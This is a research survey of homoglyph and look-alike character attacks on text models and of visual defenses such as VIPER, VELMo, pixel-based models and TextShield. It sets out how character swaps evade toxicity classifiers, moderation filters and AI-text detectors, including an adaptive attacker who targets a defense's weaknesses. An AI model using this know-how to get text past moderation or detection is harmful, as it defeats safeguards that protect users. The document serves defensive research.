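# Visual character embeddings and pixel-based text models as defenses against homoglyph attacks

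## How look-alike characters break a text model

A homoglyph attack disguises text from software while leaving it readable to people. The attacker replaces some characters with others that look identical or nearly identical but have different numbers in Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to the characters of the world's writing systems. Latin a is U+0061, for example, and Cyrillic а is U+0430. Few readers could tell the two apart, but a program receives the numbers, which makes the letters as distinct as a and q. Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, mention abusive comments and fake domain names among the uses of this technique. Creo and Pudasaini (2024), in *SilverSpeak*, showed that it also gets machine-written text past AI-text detectors.

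Homoglyph attacks exploit the difference between how text looks and how a computer stores it, so one family of defenses gives the model access to the text's appearance. Some systems represent each character by its drawn shape, and others convert the whole text into an image and read that. How much these defenses can help depends on where the damage happens, and finding that out requires tracing a word both to the reader's eye and into the model.

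### Two routes from the same characters

A computer stores text as a sequence of codepoints, the numbers that Unicode assigns to characters. A font gives each codepoint a shape, called a glyph, and the reader sees only the glyphs. A homoglyph is a character whose glyph is identical or nearly identical to another character's. The degree of similarity depends on the font. For example, capital I, lowercase l and the digit 1 look almost the same in many sans-serif fonts but are easy to tell apart in others.

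The main public list of look-alike characters is the confusables table in the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), or Technical Standard #39. Each line maps a character to its prototype, the character that represents everything of that shape. For example, "0441 ; 0063" maps Cyrillic с to Latin c. The table has about 6,565 entries, according to *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* by the software developer paultendo. To compare two strings (leaving aside text that runs from right to left), a program splits accented letters into letter and accent, drops invisible characters, replaces each remaining character with its prototype, and splits accents again. The result is called a skeleton, and two strings are confusable if their skeletons match.

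A language model processes text from its codepoints, without using glyphs. A tokenizer splits the codepoints, or the bytes that encode them, into units from a fixed vocabulary. Each unit has an identification number, which the model uses to look up an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training that represents the unit.

Replacing the c and both o's in "school" with Cyrillic look-alikes leaves a word that still reads as "school" on screen. In UTF-8, the usual way to store Unicode text as bytes, a basic Latin letter takes one byte and a Cyrillic letter takes two, so the word grows from 6 bytes to 9. *Beyond Two Bytes per Letter* (2026) traces the effect of this difference on the price of running models on Cyrillic languages. The input a model receives depends on the units it works with.

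| Unit | "school" | "school" with three Cyrillic letters |
|---|---|---|
| Word | the vocabulary entry "school" | a marker for "unknown word" |
| Subword | usually one piece | several short pieces |
| Character | s, c, h, o, o, l | s, U+0441, h, U+043E, U+043E, l |
| Byte | 73 63 68 6F 6F 6C | 73 D1 81 68 D0 BE D0 BE 6C |

A word-level model loses the most information. It gives every word outside its vocabulary the same marker, and so the same embedding, which preserves nothing of "school". Some subword tokenizers still use such a marker when none of their pieces fit. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of fourteen tokenizers, gives an example from multilingual BERT, an older Google model, which marked the correct Turkish word "ineğin" as unknown but split the misspelling "inekin" into two usable pieces.

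Most current models split text into subwords. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single symbols and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighboring pair until the vocabulary is full, so common words become single tokens and rare ones are split into several fragments. Look-alikes cause trouble because they mix alphabets within a word, not because Cyrillic itself is hard to process. An example in *UTF-8 Plumbing* (2025) shows that the tokenizer of the Chinese model Qwen3 has a single token for the six bytes of "рад". But Creo and Pudasaini point out that training text rarely combines alphabets within a word, so the merges that would hold such a word together never form. *Robust Open-Vocabulary Translation from Visual Text Representations* (Salesky, Etter and Post, 2021) gives a real example with a digit as the look-alike: "really" is one token, but with 1 in place of l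 it becomes five, beginning with "re" and "a". In one of the paper's Russian test sentences, where each word had an 80% chance of receiving Latin look-alikes, a subword translation model turned "I'm going to tell you about that technology" into "I'm going to put my mouth in the dam of ecsta chhallogi."

A character-level model still receives three of the six letters in the altered "school" unchanged, but the other three help only if it has learned something useful about them. If Cyrillic о never occurred in training, its embedding still holds its random initial values, and if it occurred in Russian text, the embedding reflects Russian usage. Eger and colleagues trained a character-based language model that covered the first 30,000 Unicode characters on a corpus of a billion words, then listed the nearest neighbors of e, i and A among the learned embeddings. Most were Chinese, Japanese or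 Korean characters, apparently there by chance. Training on text alone had taught the model almost nothing about which characters look alike. Character-level models can fail badly as a result. The translation model of this kind that Salesky and colleagues tested on Russian scored 0.2 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a human translation, when each word had a 50% chance of alteration. Their subword model scored 25.4 on clean text.

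Byte-level models have no unknown symbols, because all text consists of the same 256 byte values. A look-alike character still gives them a different and longer sequence. They also split all text, altered or not, into more tokens than other models do. In the comparison by Altıntaş and colleagues, the byte-level tokenizer used 4.4 tokens per English word, while the other thirteen used between 1.1 and 1.8.

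### How much a broken token costs

The harm depends heavily on the task. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models of about a billion parameters that differed only in their tokenizers, then asked them easy questions, such as the capital of France, with look-alikes in the text. On average, the models lost 11% of the accuracy they had on clean text. The byte-level model lost 6%, and the worst model, which used the tokenizer from Cohere's Aya, lost 28%. The test was built from only forty English questions, so differences of a few points between models mean little, but the average loss is clearly mild.

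Large models do even better. In *Your LLM reads Unicode codepoints, not glyphs*, paultendo reports that GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 interpreted every altered document correctly, even with 57% of the characters replaced, although one contract grew from 881 tokens to 4,567. A model can usually infer a damaged word from the intact words around it, but it cannot infer a digit in an exam question this way. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular chatbots correctly read many homoglyphs but not all, and shows a variant of the digit 7 that people read easily but Google's Gemini did not recognize.

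Classifiers are the softer target. Several detectors of machine-written text rely on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a language model finds a text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(tᵢ) )

Here N is the number of tokens and p(tᵢ) is the probability of each token given those before it. Machine-written text tends to have low perplexity. Creo and Pudasaini explain that homoglyphs raise N and lower the probabilities. Since the formula divides by N, the text must look more human because its average token becomes less likely, not because it has more tokens. Across seven detectors, they found that the correlation between verdict and truth, where 1 is perfect and 0 is guesswork, fell from 0.64 to 0.17 with 5% of characters replaced and to −0.01 with every possible character replaced. They also examined the internal representations of a detector that does not use perplexity. Unaltered human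 and machine texts formed two separate clusters, but altered texts of both kinds formed a third cluster, in a region where the final classification step had not learned to separate them.

Newer classifiers are still vulnerable. In *Antares-Smaug*, Khan and P (2026) attacked Laya, a model that picks one of several options for a given text, with twelve Unicode tricks, including Greek look-alikes, full-width letters and invisible characters. On average, their fine-tuned version of Laya got 35% of its previously correct answers wrong. The worst character edit, which put an invisible space after every character, raised that to 72%. Errors increased with the number of tokens.

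### Rates per character and rates per word

Experiments describe the strength of an attack by a perturbation rate, p, which can apply to characters or to whole words. Eger and colleagues alter each character independently with probability p, so a word of n letters stays intact with probability (1 − p)ⁿ if every letter has a look-alike. For a six-letter word, that is 53% at p = 0.1, 26% at p = 0.2 and 5% at p = 0.4. Salesky and colleagues apply p to whole words, so p = 0.1 leaves 90% of them intact. A rate of 0.1 per character therefore alters almost as many six-letter words as a rate of 0.5 per word, and comparing two defenses at "the same p" can be badly misleading.

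Replacing characters can affect tokens more than words. In an example by Creo and Pudasaini, changing 10% of the characters changed the tokenization 70% of the time, probably in part because each damaged word contributes several tokens instead of one. The harm to a model's performance on a task also isn't proportional to the share of characters replaced. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested a detector of machine-written text built on RoBERTa, a widely used subword model. The detector missed 13% of machine-written texts when 5% of their characters were replaced, 32% at 10%, and 41% at both 20% and 30%.

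### Homoglyphs, accents and leetspeak

Look-alike substitutions come in several kinds, and a defense that handles one may be useless against another. Exact homoglyphs such as Cyrillic а barely change the picture of the text, if at all, so a defense that works from the picture has little to correct. A defense that works from codepoints needs an explicit table of look-alikes. NFKC, Unicode's standard clean-up procedure, converts stylistic variants such as full-width or mathematical bold letters to plain ones, but it leaves Cyrillic letters alone because Unicode defines them as separate characters, not as variants of Latin letters.

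Accented variants such as â for a add a few pixels and stay easy to read, but they can do far more harm than exact homoglyphs. In tests by Altıntaş and colleagues, models lost 60% of their clean accuracy on English text covered in accents. Of the fourteen tokenizers, only one had NFKC built in. The model using it lost 9% on stylized letters, while the others lost around 60%, but it had no such advantage on accents. A program can strip accents by splitting each letter from its marks and deleting the marks. This does little harm in English, but in Turkish, where ş and s are different letters, the same models lost 16% on text typed without the special letters.

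Leetspeak, such as "1337" for "leet", depends on convention as much as on shape. Salesky and colleagues remark that in many fonts "4" looks no more like "a" than "7" looks like "z". Readers who know the convention still read "4" as "a", but a model that processes only shapes has no particular basis for doing so.

### Four responses and two kinds of attacker

Character recovery maps unusual characters back to standard ones before the model reads the text. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a detector of machine-written text, uses a hand-picked confusables table to replace homoglyphs, then strips accents and invisible characters. It cleans the texts it classifies but not its training data, because cleaning that data removed altered examples the model could learn from. Recovery takes little computation, but Unicode's official confusables table is poorly suited to rewriting text because it matches characters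 by shape, regardless of meaning. It maps the digit 1 to the letter l, and the old long s in "teſt" to f, which yields "teft". It would also garble genuine Russian by replacing Cyrillic letters with Latin ones. A program can avoid that by correcting only words that mix alphabets, but then it misses "ѕсоре" written wholly in Cyrillic.

In adversarial training, a model learns from examples altered as an attacker would alter them. Khan and P found that fine-tuning on such examples cut the success rate of newly worded injected instructions from 33% to 3%, but reduced the loss from character edits only from 25% to 20%.

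Visual character embeddings replace each character's learned vector with one computed from its image, so Cyrillic о and Latin o start with almost the same vector. Eger and colleagues proposed them as a defense in 2019. The most thorough response is to draw the whole text as an image, cut it into slices or small patches, and feed those to the model in place of tokens. Salesky and colleagues did this for translation, and the language model PIXEL later used the same approach for text in general.

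Both visual methods need a font, and how well they protect depends on who chooses it. In the first threat model, the attacker chooses the characters and the defender chooses the font. For example, a comment form or an email filter receives codepoints, and the defender's software draws them. Salesky and colleagues note that text drawn this way always has the same background, size and typeface. The attacker can change the picture only by choosing other codepoints, and the codepoints that best fool a human reader change it least.

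In the second threat model, the attacker supplies the image itself, as a screenshot, scan or photograph. The defender no longer controls how the text is drawn, so the attacker can choose the typeface, clutter the background or change single pixels in ways that no sequence of characters could produce. Homoglyphs hardly matter here because the model receives no codepoints.

In either setting, attackers also differ in what they know. Eger and colleagues' attacker swaps characters at random and needs no knowledge of the target. An adaptive attacker knows the defense, or at least tries many variants and keeps what works. Against Laya behind a text-cleaning filter, Khan and P's average attack string succeeded 18% of the time, while picking the best of 34 strings for each text succeeded 84% of the time.

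## VIPER and visual character embeddings as a defense, 2019

Researchers were computing character embeddings from images several years before anyone used them for security. They wanted a better way to handle Chinese and Japanese, which have thousands of characters. Many of these characters are rare in training data, so a model that learns a separate embedding for each character learns little about the rare ones. But characters often share parts that hint at their meaning or sound. For example, 雪 (snow), 雹 (hail) and 雷 (thunder) all contain 雨 (rain). A model that computes its embeddings from images of the characters may be able to use what it learns about 雪 to represent 雹.

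The same property could help against homoglyphs, because English training text rarely or never contains a Cyrillic letter inside an English word. Before Eger and colleagues tried this defense in 2019, several groups had tested image-based embeddings on ordinary text, with mixed results.

### Image-based embeddings for Chinese and Japanese

Most of these systems process the character's image with a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters across the image and so can detect the same stroke in different positions. *Deep Learning Method for Document Classification Through Image-Based Character Embedding* (Shimada, 2017) describes a convolutional autoencoder that Shimada and two colleagues first published in 2016. Its encoder f compresses the image x into a short vector, and its decoder g redraws the image from that vector. Training on 6,631 characters minimized the redrawing error,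 ‖x − g(f(x))‖², so the vectors had to preserve shape. A separate network then classified documents from the sequence of vectors.

Shimada had already considered look-alike characters, but as a nuisance in everyday Japanese rather than an attack. For example, hyphens, dashes and the Japanese long-vowel mark have different codepoints and uses, but readers work out from context which one the writer meant. Online slang also produces new substitutions faster than anyone can list them. The autoencoder gave full-width and half-width parentheses vectors that matched to two decimal places.

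It also classified documents well, identifying which of four newspapers had published an article with 87.8% accuracy, against 76.4% for embeddings learned from character identity. Both classifiers were trained with a random fifth of the characters blanked out, which keeps them from depending too heavily on any one character. In a smaller test, with ten Japanese authors and only 23 documents, the visual embeddings scored 82.6% against 78.3% with blanking, a difference of one document, and 52.2% against 65.2% without it. Kitada, Kotani and Iyatomi (2018), in *End-to-End Text Classification via Image-based Embedding using Character-level Networks*, report that blanking also raised the same method's accuracy on Japanese Wikipedia titles from 36.2% to 54.7%.

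Liu, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Character-level Compositionality with Visual Features*, dropped the redrawing step and trained the image network directly to predict a Wikipedia article's topic from its title. The visual model did slightly worse overall than ordinary embeddings, scoring 54.0% against 55.4% on simplified Chinese. On the 100 titles with the rarest characters, it did far better, scoring 53% against 25%. In Korean, however, it did worse on rare characters too, scoring 33% against 44%. It took 30 times as long to train, but the two models ran equally fast afterwards.

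A character's shape can also mislead, since 土 means soil but the nearly identical 士 is a suffix for people who do something, like "-er" in "fighter". Dai and Cai (2017), in *Glyph-aware Embedding of Chinese Characters*, therefore tested visual embeddings alone and added to ordinary ones. In predicting the next character of a text, ordinary embeddings reached a perplexity of 47.5 (lower is better) and visual ones 55.5, and combining them gave no improvement. The combination did help in splitting Chinese sentences into words. *ChineseBERT* (2021), a paper on a Chinese language model, reports that early work on character images gave no consistent gain across tasks.

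### VIPER and its three character spaces

Eger and colleagues used visual similarity for both attack and defense. Their attack program, VIPER (short for "visual perturber"), replaces each character with probability p. It picks each replacement from up to 20 look-alikes listed in a chosen character space. For example, VIPER(0.4, DCES) gives each character a 40% chance of being replaced by a look-alike from the space called DCES.

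The three spaces define "look-alike" differently. All of them draw on the first 30,000 Unicode characters.

| Space | How it finds look-alikes | Example | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICES (image-based) | Compares the pixels of drawn characters | Λ for A | Defense |
| DCES (description-based) | Looks for the same letter and case in Unicode's official character names | à for a | Harder attack |
| ECES (easy) | Uses one hand-picked accented form per letter | ĉ for c | Easier attack |

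To build ICES, Eger and colleagues drew each character as a 24 by 24 pixel image and joined its rows into a list of 576 numbers between 0 and 255. Two characters are neighbors if their lists have a high cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction.

DCES matches characters by their Unicode names, not their shapes. It treats à as a variant of a because à is named "LATIN SMALL LETTER A WITH GRAVE". This works well for accents but less well across alphabets. DCES treats Cyrillic и as a variant of i, which it doesn't resemble, because и is named "CYRILLIC SMALL LETTER I". It misses Cyrillic с, which looks exactly like Latin c, because с is named "CYRILLIC SMALL LETTER ES". On average, only four or five of a character's 20 neighbors in DCES are also among its 20 neighbors in ICES.

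None of the three spaces isolates exact homoglyphs, so the experiments do not test them separately, although they should be the best case for a visual defense. Eger and colleagues mention that they could have built an even simpler space from identical letters in other alphabets, such as Cyrillic а for Latin a, but they used accents instead. Their results therefore mostly concern changes that readers notice but ignore.

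### Human readers

This kind of attack is only useful if people can still read the text. To test this, Eger and colleagues had six university employees and students with native or near-native English try to recover the original sentences from versions altered by VIPER. They scored each answer by counting the single-character corrections needed to turn it into the original (the edit distance) and dividing by the length of the longer of the two.

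Even at p = 0.8, the participants recovered at least 93% of the characters on average, whichever space VIPER used. Accents from ECES hardly affected them. They restored 75% of the sentences with these accents perfectly, compared with 72.5% of unaltered sentences, in which they also made copying mistakes, particularly with quotation marks. ICES was the hardest to read, probably because it can turn one letter into another, such as h into b, and also alters digits, which readers can't guess from context.

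A 7% error rate is still about one wrong character in every two or three words, from people who were deliberately decoding the text. *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (Seth, Stureborg and colleagues, 2023) applied DCES to online comments and found the results very hard to read at high perturbation rates. Attackers who want people to read their text would probably stay well below p = 0.8, so model results at low and moderate rates are more informative.

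### The damage to four tasks

Eger and colleagues attacked models on four tasks:

- **Pronunciation:** turning the spelling of an English word into a sequence of sounds.
- **Tagging:** labeling each word in a sentence as a noun, verb and so on.
- **Chunking:** grouping words into phrases, such as noun phrases.
- **Toxic-comment classification:** assigning online comments to any of six categories, such as insult or threat.

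To compare tasks with different scoring systems, "Text Processing Like Humans Do: Visually Attacking and Shielding NLP Systems" divides each model's score under attack by its score on clean text, s*(p) = s(p)/s(0). A value of 0.6 means the model kept 60% of its clean performance.

Pronunciation suffered most at low rates. With DCES at p = 0.1, the model lost 40% of its clean performance. The score is the inverse of the number of errors, so the model made about 1.7 times as many errors. Each input is a single word, so one altered letter changes a large part of it. Tagging held up better, but at p = 0.4 all three taggers tested, including two established ones from other groups, fell below 60% of their clean scores. Chunking scores fell further. The largest loss in any experiment was 82%.

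Toxic-comment classification seemed the most robust, with a loss of 30% only at p = 0.9, but its metric understates the damage. That metric, the area under the ROC curve, is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for random guessing, so it can't lose much more than half its value. If the clean score was 0.98, for example, a 30% loss would leave 0.69, a loss of about 60% of the classifier's advantage over guessing. At p = 0.1, VIPER already lowered the predicted toxicity of 24% of toxic comments. It chose characters at random, but in 55% of these successes it altered at least one word from a list of 20 common insults. An attacker who altered only the insults would need far fewer changes.

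The models, which had no information about shape, did about equally badly with DCES and ECES, although people found ECES much easier.

Later tests on Google's BERT gave conflicting results for accents. Seth and colleagues found that ECES had almost no effect on a BERT-based toxicity classifier, because its tokenizer turned "Ťĥâňk ýôŭ" back into "Thank you". Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2022), in *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers*, found that ECES at p = 0.4 cut the share of offensive tweets detected by two other BERT-based classifiers from 61% to 7% and from 69% to 6%. Differences in how the systems clean their input are a likely cause, but neither paper establishes this. Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, report that RoBERTa also failed on their collection of nine character-level attacks, which included visual ones.

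### VELMo, a language model with visual letters

For tasks that work on whole words or sentences, Eger and colleagues built their visual defense into ELMo, a 2018 language model that other systems used for its word embeddings. ELMo starts with an embedding for each character in a word. Filters slide along these embeddings and combine them into one vector for the word. A two-layer language model then processes the sentence in both directions and adjusts each word's vector to fit its context. Because ELMo builds every word from its characters, it has no unknown words.

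They trained two versions. SELMo, the standard one, learns its character embeddings as usual, but for 30,000 characters instead of the original 256. VELMo, the visual one, uses the 576 pixel values from ICES and keeps them fixed throughout training. Otherwise, training would adjust the embeddings of common letters to suit clean English but leave those of unseen look-alikes unchanged, gradually destroying the similarity between them. For the pronunciation task, which doesn't need word embeddings, they fed the pixel values straight into the task model.

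Visual character embeddings brought the model's representations of altered text closer to those of the original. Eger and colleagues averaged the word embeddings of each sentence and checked whether a clean sentence was closer to its altered version than to a random other sentence. With DCES at p = 0.4, this was true for 81% of sentences in VELMo and 38% in SELMo. When every character was replaced, the figures fell to 34% and 1%.

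That standard is easy to meet, however. In direct comparisons, VELMo usually gave a clean sentence and its altered version a slightly higher similarity than SELMo did. SELMo can infer many altered letters from the surrounding text, so visual embeddings help it less than they would help a model that doesn't use context.

### Four shields compared

Eger and colleagues compared visual embeddings with adversarial training, a combination of the two, and what they call rule-based recovery. For adversarial training, they altered the training texts at p = 0.2, using look-alikes from ICES. The test texts used DCES or ECES, so most of the replacements in the DCES tests were new to the model. For rule-based recovery, they replaced every non-standard character with the closest standard letter or punctuation mark in ICES before passing the text to the model.

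They measured each shield's benefit as the gain in score under attack, in percentage points of the unshielded model's clean score.

Visual embeddings alone helped a great deal with pronunciation, where adversarial training didn't help at all against DCES, but they slightly reduced performance on tagging and chunking. The authors suggest that ELMo's many layers dampen the visual signal. Another likely cause is that the network never saw accented letters in training. Its embedding for ĉ may be close to that for c, but clean English text contains no c with a mark above it, so the network's reaction to one is left undetermined by training.

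Adversarial training supplies those examples. Against DCES at p = 0.5, it raised tagging by 12 points and chunking by 17. Adding visual embeddings increased the tagging gain to about 20 points, even though the embeddings alone had a negative effect. The two methods probably complement each other because visual embeddings let training on one character generalize to others that look like it. SELMo has separate embeddings for ĉ, ć and č, so learning that ĉ behaves like c doesn't help it with the other two. In VELMo, all three are close together, so an example with one also trains the model on the others.

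Part of the gain from adversarial training does not come from learning look-alikes. Models trained on texts with random character replacements also became more robust, though less so than models trained with visual replacements. This resembles the effect of the blanked-out characters in Shimada's experiments, because a classifier that has learned to handle missing letters can also handle unreadable ones.

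Even with the combined shield, scores stayed well below their clean levels. The unshielded taggers had already fallen below 60% of their clean scores at p = 0.4, so a 20-point gain from the shield at p = 0.5 leaves them below 80%. At p = 0.9, the shielded chunking model kept less than 60% of its clean score.

Recovery worked best where the alterations were simple. On ECES, it brought every task almost back to its clean level at any perturbation rate, because the nearest standard letter to ĉ, for example, is c. Recovery slightly reduced performance on clean text, where it corrupted genuine foreign words. It also consistently beat visual embeddings alone, although both use the same pixel values. After recovery, the model receives the kind of text it was trained on. Eger and colleagues compare this to translating a foreign text into English before classifying it, and compare visual embeddings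 to applying an English classifier directly to the foreign text.

On the harder DCES alterations, adversarial training combined with visual embeddings beat recovery on every task except toxic-comment classification. Recovery replaces each altered character with a single letter. If an attacker writes и for i, the letter closest in shape is not i, so the model receives a clean but wrong word. A visual embedding preserves the odd shape, and a model with adversarial training can use the rest of the word to interpret it.

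One toxic comment from the paper shows how differently the shields can behave. Human raters put it in four of the six categories. Each figure below is the sum of the six probabilities that one model predicted for the comment.

| Text | No shield | Adversarial training | Visual embeddings | Both | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.29 | 3.16 | 2.93 | 3.11 | 3.57 |
| ECES, p = 0.1 | 0.11 | 1.05 | 1.37 | 2.05 | 3.57 |
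| DCES, p = 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.18 | 3.36 | 3.16 | 1.69 |

Recovery completely undid the ECES perturbation but got the DCES version wrong, while visual embeddings did much better on DCES. This comment was picked as an illustration and doesn't represent the averages. Over the whole test set, recovery was the best defense for this task.

Recovery can work even better when the defender knows the attack. Rusert and colleagues tested VIPER on five offensive-language classifiers, using DCES and ECES at p = 0.1 and p = 0.4. The classifiers' detection rate for offensive tweets fell by an average of 37 percentage points. They then cleaned the text by replacing each unusual character with the letter in its Unicode name, which reduced the average drop to 7 points. With ECES, each classifier's results after cleaning were the same at both rates, which suggests that the cleaning removed the attack completely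 and that the remaining differences came from the cleaning itself.

This test favors the cleaning step, which can reverse the attack because DCES takes its replacements from the same list of names. The step would fail on Cyrillic с, whose name contains "ES" and not "C". Still, a simple lookup undid most of the damage without retraining, and any visual defense has to justify its added complexity against that baseline.

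### Why raw pixels are a weak measure of similarity

Part of VELMo's trouble lies in the 576 numbers themselves. The cosine similarity of two images u and v is

cos(u, v) = Σ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ · ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity compares two character images using pixels at the same position. If ink counts as 1 and background as 0, a vertical stroke one pixel wide that runs the full height of a 24 by 24 image is a list of 24 ones and 552 zeros. Moving the stroke one column to the right leaves it looking the same to a reader, but no pixel has ink in both images, so their similarity is zero. Erasing the bottom half of the original stroke is a much more visible change, yet it gives a similarity of 12/(√24 · √12) = 0.71.

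Reversing the pixel values, so that the background is bright and the ink is dark, doesn't solve the problem. Eger and colleagues give the range of values but don't say which end is the background, so the table shows both versions.

| Full stroke compared with | Background 0, ink 255 | Background 255, ink 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The same stroke, one column over | 0 | 0.96 |
| Its top half | 0.71 | 0.99 |
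| An empty square | undefined | 0.98 |

With a bright background, the empty space that the images share dominates the comparison, so they all look similar. The stroke is even more similar to an empty square than to a shifted copy of itself.

Real letters have thicker strokes with gray edges, so a one-pixel shift affects them less, but the weakness remains for larger changes in size or position. Eger and colleagues acknowledge that their embeddings give low similarity to the letter s and its small raised form ˢ, and suggest using a convolutional network that ignores size. Earlier results were consistent with this. When Dai and Cai fed raw pixels through a single linear layer instead of a convolutional network, perplexity rose from 55.5 to 71.5. Shimada also found that the autoencoder slightly outperformed principal component analysis, a linear method of compressing images, and attributed this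 partly to the autoencoder's tolerance of shifts.

VELMo's convolutional filters run along the letters of a word, not across each letter's image. Nothing in its design reflects that the 25th number in an embedding is the pixel directly below the first. The model has to learn from examples which of the 576 numbers are related, and clean English text contains only a few dozen different character images to learn from.

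Seth and colleagues later measured how well pixel similarity matches human judgment. They collected about 30,000 judgments on the legibility of altered words, then used the average similarity between a word's original and altered letters to try to predict whether the word was legible. Predictions based on raw pixels had an F1 score of 0.845, where 1 is perfect, and those based on features from an OCR model had a score of 0.868. For words with more than 40% of their letters altered, the scores fell to 0.583 and 0.654.

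The difference is modest, and in a pilot study comparing altered words built from different image models' neighbors, the researchers preferred the ones based on raw pixels most often. Characters that overlap almost completely almost certainly look alike, but characters that overlap very little can also look alike to a reader. Pixel similarity therefore works well for exact homoglyphs and small accents, but poorly for raised, shrunken or restyled letters. The glyph encoders that other researchers built in 2020 and 2021 learn their measure of similarity instead.

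### An attacker who knows the embeddings

Eger and colleagues used ICES for the defense but not for the attack. They explain that using it for both would be very unrealistic, because the defender would know exactly which similarities the attacker was using, and that text perturbed with ICES is harder for people to read. The choice makes the test stricter, because an attack with ICES would pick characters whose pixel values are close to the original's, and a pixel-based defense handles those best.

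But it doesn't test the opposite case. An adaptive attacker would use ICES to find characters that people can read but whose pixel values are far from the original's, such as the raised ˢ. To defeat recovery, the attacker would look for characters whose nearest standard letter is the wrong one. DCES includes some of these by accident, which is probably why it damages the shielded models more than ECES does, but VIPER picks among its neighbors without checking which ones the defense gets wrong.

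Such an attack would take little effort. Anyone with the same font and drawing software can reproduce VELMo's character embeddings, and a laptop can compare 52 letters with 30,000 characters in seconds, since this takes only about 1.6 million similarity calculations. The attacker would still have to discard the unreadable candidates, but could do that by eye or with a model like the one Seth and colleagues trained on their legibility judgments, which reached an F1 score of 0.905.

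Adversarial training might weaken this attack if the defender trained on the same characters, as it did for ordinary look-alikes. Until this is tested, the 20-point gain on tagging shows protection only against an attacker who replaces characters at random and ignores the defense. An attacker limited to exact homoglyphs has few ways to improve on random replacement, but one who only needs the text to stay readable has many more, and researchers later used some of them against models that read whole images of text.

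## Learned glyph encoders in moderation and translation, 2020 and 2021

Raw pixels work poorly as input when letters are shifted or resized. A convolutional network can learn to ignore such changes, but only if its training rewards this. In 2020, two groups replaced raw pixels with convolutional networks, one for English text and the other for Chinese content moderation. A third group, working on translation, compressed the pixels without training a network. A 2021 system offered an alternative to all three by repairing altered text before it reached any model.

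### A stronger attack but a similar defense

Liu, Jiang and Wu (2020), in *Visual Attack and Defense on Text*, objected that VIPER's image-based space misses look-alikes that differ in size or placement and includes some characters that people can hardly recognize. To find better look-alikes, they drew 4,378 characters in eight fonts, two sizes and twenty rotations, added noise, and trained a network to identify the character in each image. They used 1,152 numbers from the network's last convolutional layer as the character's vector. Later layers worked less well, probably because they specialize in telling characters apart and so discard the resemblances an attacker needs.

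Three volunteers checked the nearest neighbors of the 52 upper- and lowercase letters and kept those that looked similar. The learned features yielded 697 look-alikes, and raw pixels yielded 572.

The defense used a second, smaller network to turn the image of each character into an embedding, and a character-level classifier processed the sequence of embeddings. The two parts were trained together on labeled news articles, encyclopedia entries and Yelp reviews. The unprotected classifier represented every unfamiliar character as a row of zeros, so the attack had much the same effect as deleting letters.

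In the 2019 experiments, some look-alikes appeared in both the training and test attacks. Liu, Jiang and Wu made the test stricter by dividing these shared characters between the two attacks, so a model could not succeed by memorizing them. The visual classifier was still more robust than the ordinary one and performed as well on clean text. Adversarial training raised its accuracy on altered encyclopedia entries by a further 35%, though the combination still lost up to 15% on Yelp reviews.

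But the learned encoder added little. Replacing it with the fixed pixel vectors from 2019, while keeping the adversarial training, gave comparable results. After the encoder was trained on news, its similarity scores between the letter z and two of its variants were only 0.77 and 0.69. This is probably because the attack's network was trained on 320 versions of each character, while the defense's network learned only what helped it classify documents.

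### TextShield and Chinese moderation

Chinese internet users disguise words in more ways than VIPER does. Li, Du and colleagues (2020), in *TextShield*, sorted over 98% of a sample of real altered posts into six types:

| Alteration | Example |
|---|---|
| Stray character inserted | 傻逼 (an insult) → 傻&逼 |
| Pinyin, the standard Latin spelling | 智障 (idiot) → zhi zhang |
| Character split into its parts | 炸弹 (bomb) → 火乍弓单 |
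| Traditional form of a character | 裸体 (nude) → 裸體 |
| Look-alike | 赌博 (gambling) → 堵搏 |
| Sound-alike | 色情 (porn) → 涩情 |

Stray characters and pinyin were the most common, so a defense based only on shape would miss much of the problem.

TextShield first passes the text through a correction model, built like a translation model but trained to turn altered Chinese into standard Chinese. It learned from two million pairs of altered and original sentences for each task. A classifier then represents each character of the corrected text by three vectors of 128 numbers:

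- **Meaning:** learned from the characters that tend to appear nearby.
- **Shape:** computed from a 24 by 24 pixel color image by a small convolutional network called g-CNN, which trains together with the classifier. Its last step averages each filter's response over the whole image, which should make position matter less.
- **Sound:** learned in the same way as meaning, but from the pinyin.

The system combines the three vectors either at the start or after a separate network has processed each one. The table shows results for one abusive-comment classifier using the second method. The attack in the last column is TextBugger, a program that alters up to four of the words that most influence the classification. Pycorrector is an existing Chinese spelling corrector.

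| Defense | Accuracy on clean text | Real altered abuse detected (up to three alterations) | TextBugger's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 48% | 86% |
| Pycorrector | 84% | 51% | 83% |
| Three embeddings | 87% | 73% | 62% |
| Correction model | 87% | 87% | 38% |
| Both | 88% | 92% | 22% |

Performance on clean text fell only slightly, although one version that joined the vectors at the start lost three points. The correction model helped more than the embeddings, but it had trained on the same six types of alteration that TextBugger used, so the last column probably overstates how well it would handle new ones.

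No experiment isolates the contribution of shape. Every Chinese version that used embeddings used all three. A system tested on English film reviews left out the sound embedding and reduced the attack's success rate from 88% to about 27%, but it also included the correction model.

Later evidence suggests that shape and sound features provide little protection by themselves. *RoChBert* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022), which shares authors with TextShield, tested attacks on ChineseBERT, a model pretrained with both kinds of features. TextBugger fooled ChineseBERT on 93% of product and hotel reviews and 70% of news articles, compared with 97% and 58% for ordinary BERT.

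Zhang and colleagues also found that g-CNN still depends on the position of strokes. It places 微 close to 徵, which has the same left-to-right layout, but far from 薇, which contains all of 微, because the extra strokes at the top of 薇 push the rest down. Their own system also compares stroke order, and links 7,707 characters in a graph of characters that look or sound alike. It builds on an earlier graph from *Enhancing Model Robustness By Incorporating Adversarial Knowledge Into Semantic Representation* (2021).

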